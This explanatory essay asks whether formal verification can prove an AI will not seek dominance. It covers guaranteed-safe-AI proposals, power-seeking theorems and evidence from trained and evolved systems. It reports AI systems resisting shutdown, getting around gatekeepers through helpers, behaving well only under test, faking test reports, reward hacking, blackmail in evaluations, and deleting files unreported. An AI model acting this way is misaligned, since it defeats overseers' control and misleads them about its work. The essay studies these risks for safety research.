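# Can formal verification guarantee that an AI system will not seek dominance?

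## What would a proof that an AI will not seek dominance have to show?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must always or never do. Engineers write the specification and the proof in a formal language so that a computer program can check each step of the proof. They were routinely checking chip designs this way by 2000, according to Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023). Verification is still rare in production software, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026).

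Some researchers want to apply formal verification to advanced AI. One of their worries is dominant behaviour, in which a system gains or keeps control over people or resources against the wishes of those entitled to decide. A developer who could prove that a system will never behave this way would not have to rely on its past good behaviour.

Testing shows that a system has behaved well so far. Testers run the system on inputs they choose and look for failures, but they can miss some. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got round its safeguards within a day. They also consider a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without anyone intervening. Its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while the roads stay as they were. If human drivers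 start behaving more aggressively around such cars, the old record may no longer apply. A system that can recognise a test may also behave well only during tests.

### An agent that may hold ten servers

For example, a small program might manage a company's computing jobs. It starts with no servers. At every step, it checks how much work is queued, then requests a server, releases one, or waits. The programmer's one restriction is that the program requests a server only when it holds fewer than ten. The specification is that the program never holds more than ten.

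A tester could run the agent for a while and watch the count. But if the amount of waiting work can be low, medium or high at each step, a run of only 100 steps can unfold in 3^100 ways, roughly 5 × 10^47, and nobody can try more than a sliver of them. A proof by induction deals with all of them in a few lines. Write n(t) for the number of servers the agent holds after t steps. At the start n(0) = 0, which is within the limit. Now suppose that n(t) ≤ 10 after some number of steps t, and look at the next step:

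- If the agent waits, n(t+1) = n(t) ≤ 10.
- If it releases a server, n(t+1) = n(t) − 1 ≤ 9.
- If it requests a server, the restriction means that n(t) ≤ 9, so n(t+1) ≤ 9 + 1 = 10.

The count starts within the limit and no single step can take it past the limit, so the limit holds after any number of steps and for any pattern of work, including patterns no tester would think of.

Software can do this kind of reasoning automatically. A model checker examines every state the model can reach, which for this agent means the eleven counts from zero to ten. Theorem proving builds a deductive argument like the induction above, and it also works for systems with infinitely many states. Either method is sound if it never certifies a property that the model lacks.

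Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but checking one takes little computation. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that is 300 lines of Python. This matters for AI safety because an AI system that nobody trusts can write the proof, and a short program that people can read will reject it if any step fails.

### What the proof leaves out

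The proof is correct, but its result can fail in practice because the induction assumes that each request takes effect before the next one. Suppose the supplier takes two steps to deliver. The agent holds nine servers, requests one, still sees nine at the next step and requests another. Both arrive, and the agent now holds eleven.

The limit itself may also be a poor choice, since each of the ten servers might contain thousands of processors. The agent might even keep its ten servers when the company wants them back. That would be dominant behaviour on a small scale, and the proof doesn't rule it out because the specification only limits the number of servers.

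The agent could also get servers through someone else. It might persuade an employee, or pay another program, to rent fifty machines and run its jobs there, while its own count stays at ten. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a method for checking proofs about an AI agent's requests before they run. Its guarantees depend on the model covering every relevant change while the agent runs, "including outside changes", so the paper stresses restricting what the agent can reach.

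### The general form of the claim

A claim of this kind has three parts: a system S, a model E of the environments in which S may run, and a property P. It reads:

*Every behaviour of S, in every environment that E allows, satisfies P.*

If B(S, e) is the set of behaviours that the system S can show in environment e, the proof must show that for every e in E, every behaviour in B(S, e) satisfies the property P.

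In the example, S is the program with its restriction. E contains every pattern of work, and suppliers that deliver at most one server per request and do so before the next step. P is the statement that n(t) ≤ 10 for all t. E excludes the slow supplier, and P omits the company's wish to have its servers back. E also excludes the helpful employee, and P omits what that employee holds because it counts only what the agent itself holds.

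S can also go wrong, because somebody may change the program after the proof is finished, or a machine may run a different version. Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme, that anyone who receives a proof from someone else needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in front of them.

One remedy for a doubtful E is to make it larger. Suppose the company is unsure how its supplier handles orders, so it models each request as bringing zero, one or two servers. The induction now fails at nine, because nine plus two is eleven. The programmer can fix this by allowing requests only at eight or fewer. The new proof covers more suppliers, but the agent will sometimes stop at nine when it could safely have had a tenth. Engineers call this kind of E a sound over-approximation, meaning that it includes everything the real system can do and perhaps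 some things it cannot. A larger E strengthens the guarantee, but it also makes the proof harder and usually restricts the system more.

Guaranteed Safe AI, the best-known framework for AI, has this same form, with a "world model" as E and a "safety specification" as P. Both are far harder to write for dominance. A count is no longer enough for P, which has to capture what it means to control people and who is entitled to decide. The formal definitions of power that researchers have proposed cover only part of this. E has to include people whom the system might persuade and programs it might pay. Some questions about programs are also undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers them correctly in every case, but particular programs can still have proofs, as the server agent does.

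Proving a narrower P may still be useful. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that verification cannot remove every risk, but that securing only the parts people can formally define would substantially reduce the ways an AI agent could exploit a system.

### Designed, trained and evolved systems

The difficulty of the proof depends heavily on how S was made. A person wrote the server agent's rule by hand, and the induction relies on that one line of code. A developer could instead train a neural network to do the job, using gradient descent to adjust the network's parameters in many small steps, each meant to improve its score on data or reward. Or the developer could evolve an agent by generating many candidates, keeping those that score best, varying them and repeating.

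All three methods end in a definite program, so the claim about S, E and P makes sense for each. But training and evolution select for results, so a network might stop at ten servers in every observed run without containing any part that corresponds to the restriction. It might keep requesting servers under some pattern of work that never came up in those runs. A network's size makes verification harder still. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small model of a few billion parameters is far larger than verification tools can usefully handle.

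One way around this is to leave the network unchanged and put the restriction in a simple gatekeeper outside it, which blocks any request once the count reaches ten. The same induction still works, because its third case depends only on the restriction, not on the reason for the request. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* takes this approach and needs no model of the agent's internal reasoning. But a gatekeeper controls only what passes through it. If the network can email the helpful employee, it may still be able to get the fifty extra machines.

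David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has the same strategy in mind. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said the idea behind his research programme was to treat unsafe AI like uranium, keeping it inside an engineered containment vessel and taking out only software that comes with a proof. He said the idea was never to prove an AI system safe.

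### The case for provable safety

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, was writing about this approach by 2013. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took up related ideas in a 2018 lecture on "intelligible intelligence". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has argued for software that carries its own safety proofs. All three co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, as did Dalrymple and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Dalrymple also launched *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and was its first director.

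Tegmark and Omohundro make the boldest case in their 2023 paper, subtitled "The Only Path to Controllable AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They argue that humanity can control such systems by building them "to provably satisfy human-specified requirements", since no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They also argue that AI will soon make this technically feasible and that nothing else can guarantee control.

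The proposal's first layer is *proof-carrying code*, software that can supply, on demand, a proof that it meets its specification. The idea goes back to George Necula's 1998 thesis. *Provably compliant hardware* provably meets its own specification, such as a processor that runs only proof-carrying code. A *provable contract* uses secure hardware to check that an action complies with a specification before a machine, such as a drone or a DNA synthesiser, carries it out. AI may write the code and the proofs, but not the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful programs people deploy will generally not be neural networks, because their workings look too messy to verify. Instead, neural networks would discover algorithms, which verified code would then carry out.

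They list "rogue power seeking AI" among the risks that such systems could counteract. In the server example, they would deal with the helpful employee by putting the restriction into every powerful machine on the market, leaving no unrestricted one to rent. This works only if the whole world adopts the standard. ARIA's programme began in 2024 partly in the hope of building agreement that powerful AI should run only behind verified gatekeepers. By May 2026 Ammann, who now directs it, judged timely international agreement less likely and had turned the programme towards making society more resilient. The forecast about AI's help with proofs has been more accurate. ARIA dropped a plan to fund specialised AI for this work because general-purpose models were likely to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway, as Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

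Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only path to controllable AGI by appealing to Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. It follows, they argue, that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find it. The inference is mathematically valid, because if the property P does not follow from the descriptions of the system S and its environment E, then some situation consistent with those descriptions breaks P. But that situation may be one the real world never produces, because the description of E allows too much. A proof may also exist that nobody has found. The theorem therefore gives a reason to distrust a system without a proof, but it does not show that the system is unsafe. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves allow that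 infrastructure might be safe without anyone writing the proof down, but they argue that people would then be acting on beliefs and evidence that an adversary could manipulate.

### The doubters

Andrew Dickson objects mainly to E. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes his observation that the guarantee for the verified software on the Perseverance Mars lander covered the code but not the landing. The paper replies that a model can support a guarantee without being exact, provided it is a sound over-approximation. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library and likes formal verification as one tool among several, thinks a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches the world.

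Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, doubts that the verifier itself can be fully trusted. A checker could contain a mistake, so it needs its own checker, and so on without end. His *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) concludes that confidence can rise with effort but never reach 100%. That is true of all mathematics, and a 300-line checker that many people have read leaves much less room for doubt than E and P do. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) goes further and holds that even if someone could build a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible. This is false for simple programs, as the server agent shows. For very complex ones, the paper relies on the judgement of researchers such as Ben Goertzel, who suspects that a proof might lose its relevance the next time physicists revise their theories.

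### Motive and means

The word "seek" suggests a motive, but a system might end up in control for two different reasons. It might have a dominance drive, which is a motive to control others as an end in itself, like the one evolution produced in some social animals. Or it might seek power as a means to another goal. An agent running a long calculation on ten servers could use an eleventh, and it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off before it finishes, even if it does not care about control at all.

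Dalrymple and colleagues give an example from training. If people reward a system for doing what they want, it could get the most reward by taking over the mechanism that hands the reward out.

A proof that a system has no dominance drive would not rule out this second route. It would also be odd to attempt, since someone would first have to define what counts as a drive inside a program. The employer who wants the servers back has the same problem whatever the agent's reason for keeping them, so P has to describe what the system does.

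## Would an AI system seek power if nobody designed it to?

Several prominent scientists take roughly the view that an AI system would have a drive for dominance only if somebody built one in. If they are right, developers could leave it out, and there would be little to prove. Critics reply that a system may still seek power as a means to another goal, and researchers have since tried to prove this mathematically.

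### The argument from evolution

Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made the sceptical case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a September 2019 essay in Scientific American. They argue that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Among our primate ancestors, clever individuals were better at winning social dominance, which helped them reproduce. But intelligence is only an ability to gain and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which hardwired survival instincts into even the simplest nervous systems. AI systems did not evolve this way, so Zador and LeCun conclude that their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

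Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. The two sexes presumably don't differ much in intelligence, so Zador and LeCun suggest that the fighting has more to do with testosterone.

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker also distinguishes intelligence from goals. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal. Human reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is a competition, but he sees no law that gives every intelligent system the same goals.

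Pinker also considers a system that does harm while pursuing an innocent goal, such as one that floods a town to maintain a dam's water level. He thinks this scenario refutes itself, because engineers able to build such a powerful machine would test it before giving it control, and a machine clever enough to carry out the plan could also understand what people had meant.

The evolutionary argument gives a good reason not to expect a dominance drive in a program that somebody writes by hand. It is weaker for evolved systems, because it assumes that AI did not go through evolution. Pinker's second argument is also hard to reconcile with his first. If goals are separate from intelligence, a machine could understand what people meant and still pursue something else, as a swindler understands what his victims want.

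### Survival and resources as means

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all goal-directed systems would protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against modification. He called these tendencies drives, although they are only means to other goals. *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the published transcript of a talk, illustrates how a harmless goal could lead to trouble with the example of a robot built only to play chess. Unless its designers are very careful, he says, it will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself and try to steal resources. Being turned off would stop it from winning games, and more computing power would help it win more of them.

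The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He also argues that agents with very different final goals would still pursue some of the same means, because those means raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Like Bostrom, Pinker believes that intelligence brings no particular goal with it, but the two disagree about what an intelligent system would do to reach its goal.

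LeCun and Zador defended their essay in an online exchange with Stuart Russell and others, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In it, Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the person switches the robot off with probability p. The robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing the button therefore gives a higher expected reward whenever p is above zero, even though nobody designed the robot to seek survival or dominance.

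LeCun replied that designers would have to be remarkably stupid to leave out safeguards. In Russell's example, the designer could add a penalty c for pressing the button, which lowers the expected reward from pressing to 1 − c. The robot then presses only if c is smaller than p, so a modest penalty is enough when the danger of being switched off is small. But this requires the designer to have thought of the button, and Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many such caveats to write into an objective one by one.

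LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks years earlier, which he used as evidence that people can correct a bad objective. Russell answered that the company had still put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people.

LeCun also argued that goals adopted as means are much weaker than hardwired ones, and cited orangutans, which don't try to dominate. But an orangutan that lives mostly alone has little to gain from controlling others, so its behaviour also fits the instrumental account. Zador made the stronger objection that attacking people is risky and therefore rarely the best plan. He suggested that a robot powerful enough to ignore that risk could instead put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent.

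Yoshua Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance that people can fix such problems, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. Alexander Turner (TurnTrout) later complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that everyone had missed the real question, which was how probable it is, given their beliefs about a system's goals, that seeking power is the best policy or that the system learns to seek it.

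### A theorem about most goals

Turner had been working on the first half of that question. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, first posted in 2019 and published in 2021) uses a standard model called a Markov decision process. It has a finite list of states, each with a reward. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the probability of moving to each possible next state. A policy is optimal if no other policy would collect more reward.

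To see how the argument works in a small case, suppose a version of the server agent maximises reward and receives a shutdown signal. If it obeys, it enters the state "off" permanently. If it ignores the signal, it moves to a waiting state, from which it can settle permanently into job A, job B or job C. Nobody knows the rewards, so we can treat each one as drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

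A far-sighted agent cares only about where it ends up, because it will spend far longer there than on the way. It therefore heads for whichever of the four end states has the highest reward. Ties have probability zero, and each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. "Off" is best with probability 1/4, so ignoring the signal is best with probability 3/4. With 99 jobs instead of three, that probability would be 99%.

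The result depends on patience. Suppose a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its face value, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Write r for the reward of being off, w for the reward of the waiting state and m for the highest of the three job rewards. After cancelling a common factor, obeying is worth r and ignoring the signal is worth (1 − γ)w + γm. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that r falls below some value equals that value. On average w is 1/2 and m, the largest of three draws, is 3/4. The probability that ignoring the signal is best is therefore

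(1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4.

An agent that looks only one step ahead is as likely to obey as not, and the probability rises to 3/4 as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues' theorem does not require rewards to be drawn at random. For example, a far-sighted agent obeys the signal if its reward function gives 9 to "off" and 5, 3 and 1 to the jobs. These four rewards can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. The 9 goes to "off" in 6 of them and to a job in the other 18, so 18 of the 24 reward functions favour ignoring the signal.

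Suppose an agent cares only about its average reward in the long run and must choose between two actions that lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes. If the first set contains a copy of the second under different labels, then for every reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour the first action as favour the second. Such models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, while staying on leads to many other states, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Most reward functions on the game Pac-Man likewise favour staying alive, including many that look nothing like the game's real scoring.

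The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The agent follows an optimal policy, which learned systems rarely do in complicated settings. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to carry over, but they have not proved it.
- The environment has the right symmetry. If chance affects the outcomes in irregular ways, one set may not contain an exact copy of the other.
- Every shuffled version of a reward function counts equally. Developers don't choose rewards by shuffling, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good one.

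Even under these assumptions, the best action is sometimes one that gives less power. Turner and colleagues measure power, roughly, by how well an agent could do on average across many goals. In one of their examples, one route leads towards three end states and another towards only two of those three. The first route gives more power, but the second is optimal with probability 2/3, because the best end state is usually one of those two, and the first route then takes longer to reach it.

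Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

### Goals that fit the training

Developers reward the behaviour they want, so training does not pick goals at random. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore consider only the goals that fit an agent's training. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible.

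The goals that fit an AI system's training can include some that nobody intended. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the end of the level. The agent's training fit the goal of reaching the end of the level as well as it fit the goal of reaching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar apply the same reasoning to shutdown. Suppose the server agent never received a shutdown signal in training, and the signal now takes it into states it has never visited. Training did not constrain the rewards of those states, so swapping the rewards of any two produces another goal that fits the training just as well.

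Suppose a training-compatible goal favours shutdown. In this model, the agent collects the reward for shutting down only once, but it can revisit some other states repeatedly. For shutdown to be the best choice, its reward must be higher than that of any state the agent can revisit often enough. Swapping its reward with that of one such state gives a goal under which the agent does better by staying on. If there are n such states, every goal that favours shutdown yields n different goals that favour avoiding it, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown. For n = 3, this is again 3/4.

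To turn this share into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal in training and that this goal is drawn uniformly at random from the set. They also assume that the agent is patient, that no reward is negative, and that no state from training is reachable from the new situation. The uniform draw is the least plausible assumption, since a training method may strongly favour some goals over others that fit the data equally well. Developers can also try to make the last assumption false by including shutdown signals in training.

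### Power cannot rank every option

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) looks for a version of the claim that does not depend on the details of reinforcement learning. He considers an agent with a randomly generated utility function, which gives each possible outcome a numerical score. The agent always chooses the option with the highest expected score. Tarsney assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to receive a given score, that no utility function is ruled out in advance, and that the agent prefers some outcomes to others.

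He treats power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery gives a probability to each outcome. He then compares pairs of positions in four ways:

| The more powerful position offers | Chance that a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| every lottery the other offers, and more | above 1/2 |
| a range extending beyond the other's in every direction | 1 |
| every lottery the other offers and more, after relabelling outcomes | at least 1/2 |
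| a range extending beyond the other's in every direction, after relabelling | above 1/2 |

Survival roughly fits the first row. A destroyed agent can no longer influence anything, so it faces a single lottery. An agent that survives can usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options too. An agent may even accept some risk of a bad outcome for the chance of a more powerful position.

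But few real choices fit any of the four rows, since most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of power can cover every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

His proof uses two positions, shown here with four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can eliminate one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please scores three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. Its expected score is 1 in the first position, where it can eliminate the bad outcome, but only 5/6 in the second. An agent that is hard to please scores one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, so its expected score is 1/3 in the first position and 1/2 in the second. Because the two agents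 want different sorts of power, nobody can predict which position a random agent will prefer without knowing how often each type occurs.

Absolute power is an exception because an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can do at least as well by its own goals as it could in any other position. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, because expected scores change smoothly with the probabilities of outcomes. The prediction that an agent will seek power is therefore strongest when the agent has a good chance of taking over completely. The prediction is much weaker in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people face rivals and lose a lot by seeking more power.

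Power as Tarsney defines it does not always come at someone else's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings, and each would defer to any proposal from the others. Each friend has absolute power over the order without taking any from the others. When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, he expects power to be at least partly competitive, but he leaves the proof to others.

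### From shutdown to catastrophe

David Thorstad, another philosopher, doubts that any of this supports fears of catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

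He argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem, which concerns whether an agent would avoid shutdown, explains why people might fail to stop a system already trying to disempower them but gives little reason to think that a system would try. An agent could seek power in the theorem's sense to save whales. This is a fair objection to the catastrophic conclusion, but a system that ignores a shutdown signal from the people entitled to send it already shows dominant behaviour, even if it does nothing worse.

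In another objection, Thorstad supposes that designers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep and can never leave. In the server example, with ten such states and three jobs, the same counting argument makes entering Dreamland best with probability 10/13, or about 77%. Either that argument is right and designers have an easy remedy, or it is wrong because a sensible agent would treat the ten states as much the same, in which case counting states is not a good guide to how the agent would treat shutdown either. The example shows that the original 3/4 figure depends partly on how the modeller divides up the world. If the three jobs counted as one, it would be 1/2.

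Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He scores helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the scores would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder as options increases the number of shuffled versions that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. This objection is a serious problem for anyone who reads the 3/4 as a forecast, and it applies equally to Krakovna and Kramar's uniform draw.

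But Thorstad's optimism about trained systems needs evidence of its own. He expects capable systems to learn reasonable values from broad training, and reports that OpenAI's language model GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A model's answer in conversation is weak evidence of what it would do if given the means, and experiments on real models test that more directly. Tarsney also notes that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

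### What this means for a single system

A modest version of the instrumental argument still holds. An agent that plans well and cares about the future can have a reason to avoid shutdown or gather resources, even without a drive to dominate. None of the theorems shows how often real systems would resist shutdown, because each depends on an assumption about how goals are distributed.

A developer who builds one agent does not draw its reward function at random from that distribution. If "off" has a reward of 9 and no job has more than 5, the far-sighted agent at the shutdown signal obeys every time, and comparing the two numbers proves it. If job A has the 9 instead, the agent ignores the signal every time, and the same comparison proves that. The 3/4 figure describes the whole collection of reward functions, so neither proof depends on it. The figure also does not apply to the original server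 program, which follows the rule its programmer wrote and does not maximise a reward.

The developer of a learned system usually doesn't know which goal it has, or whether it has one in any useful sense. Even without the uniform draw, Krakovna and Kramar's other assumptions imply that swapping two rewards is enough to produce a goal that fits the training perfectly and still leads the agent to avoid shutdown. That goal may be very unlikely, but the agent's good behaviour in training does not rule it out. A proof that the agent will accept shutdown in a new situation would have to rely on something beyond that behaviour, such as the contents of the trained network or a gatekeeper around it.

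## How have trained and evolved systems behaved?

Training and evolution select for results, so two policies (rules for choosing actions) earn the same score if they make the same choices throughout training, even if they behave differently elsewhere. The server agent, for example, can face 33 situations, one for each combination of eleven possible server counts and three levels of waiting work. Suppose it has learned exactly what to do in each of them, but a shutdown signal never came up in training. The signal could arrive in any of the 33 situations, and each time the agent could obey or carry on. That allows 2^33 policies, about 8.6 billion, with identical training scores, and only one of them obeys the signal every time. Like Turner and colleagues' 3/4, this count is not a forecast, because a training method may strongly favour policies that obey. Any such tendency would have to come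 from the method, since all these policies earn the same score.

### What gradient descent and evolution select

In gradient descent, a developer measures a network's errors on the training data with a loss function L and repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters θ by a small step:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The loss depends only on what the network does with the training data. Once the network does well on that data, ∇L(θ) is close to zero and the parameters barely change, whatever the network would do in other situations. Its behaviour in those situations depends on other things, such as its starting parameters and what it learned earlier.

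*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained copies of its language model Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better in tests where an AI system can reach its goal by unethical means. Some copies learned from scenarios much like the tests. Another learned from chats in which an AI system advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. The advice chats produced the same improvement on the tests with a twenty-eighth of the data, and the copy trained on them also did better on a broader assessment. Models that Anthropic released showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail in them, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

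Evolution leaves the same gap, but it selects for different traits. Gradient descent adjusts one network, which does not have to survive or reproduce, whereas evolution keeps and copies whole candidates. Any trait that puts more copies into the next round therefore spreads, even if the experimenter never meant to reward it. Such a trait raises a candidate's score if the experimenter scores and copies the candidates, or helps it survive and reproduce if the candidates copy themselves. The two methods overlap in practice, because developers who use gradient descent also train many networks, keep some and abandon the rest.

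### Programs that evolved

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of evolving programs that behaved in ways their makers did not intend. Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that could walk, so he selected the ones that moved fastest. Some evolved into tall towers that gained speed by falling over. In another case, an evolutionary system for repairing software changed a sorting program so that it returned an empty list, which counts as sorted because nothing in it is out of order.

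A case closer to dominance comes from Charles Ofria, who studied small programs that copy themselves and wanted to stop them from evolving to do it faster. He tested each new mutant in isolation and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to stop copying themselves during the test and to copy themselves quickly outside it. The test had removed mutants that were fast in both settings, so those that were fast only outside it could spread. The programs could not plan and did not know that anyone wanted to stop them, so a system can come to behave well only during tests without any intention to deceive.

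More recent work evolves programs that can themselves write software. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite would increase its expected utility. Zhang and colleagues tried to put the idea into practice in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), but they relied on tests instead of requiring proof, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes.

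The system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software. In each round, the system picks parents from an archive of earlier agents and has them modify their own code. It then tests the new agents on programming tasks and adds only the ones that work to the archive. The agents cannot change the procedure that picks parents and maintains the archive. During the experiment, the best score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

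Some agents also gamed the checks. They sometimes reported running tests they had never run. When Zhang and colleagues scored agents on avoiding such false reports, one agent got a perfect score by defeating the check without solving the problem. Schmidhuber's proof requirement would not necessarily have prevented this, because the fault could lie in the specification. If utility means a high score on the check, a program could correctly prove that defeating the check increases its utility.

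Later systems have made reproduction a larger part of fitness. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides evolution by valuing each agent according to what its descendants achieve. Another successor, Hyperagents, also lets agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

### Would natural selection favour selfish systems?

Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selection will act on AI systems even if nobody sets out to evolve them. Selection requires only that systems vary and compete, and many developers are already making different systems. He expects competition between companies and between armed forces to produce AI agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. He also argues that species that are selfish towards other species usually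 have an advantage over altruistic ones.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses "selfish" broadly to describe any trait that expands the influence of AI systems at people's expense. An AI manager that lays off thousands of workers may count, and so does a system that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable successors. Neither needs a selfish motive. This broad definition makes the argument's conditions easier to meet, but it also means that many "selfish" systems would do nothing against the wishes of the people entitled to decide.

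The argument relies on small differences compounding over many rounds of copying. Suppose 1% of AI systems have a trait that leads people to copy them 10% more often than the rest in each round. The ratio of systems with the trait to those without it starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 per round. After 100 rounds it is about 139 to 1, so more than 99% of systems have the trait. If the trait instead makes people copy a system 10% less often, it almost disappears over the same 100 rounds.

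The outcome therefore depends on whether selfish traits help a system get copied. The *Overview*'s examples from nature include chimpanzees that attack other communities and lions that kill cubs, but no one bred either species for good behaviour. Farmers, by contrast, have long bred from their calmer cattle. AI developers are more like farmers, since they decide which systems to develop further and can withdraw those that overreach. Ofria also controlled selection, but he could select only on the behaviour he could see. Hendrycks's remedies include carefully designing AI systems' motivations, constraining their actions, and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

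Experiments with groups of AI agents show that a bad trait can also spread without any new training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. On new problems, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

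In Vaid's experiments with networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Hendrycks's argument about selection requires that traits can pass from one system to another, and imitation evidently allows this. The argument also requires that honest agents lose out to cheats, which the experiments do not show.

### Cheating

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security startup Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks and reports results for 20 models in 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. For example, one agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another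 team was still using and did not report the deletion.

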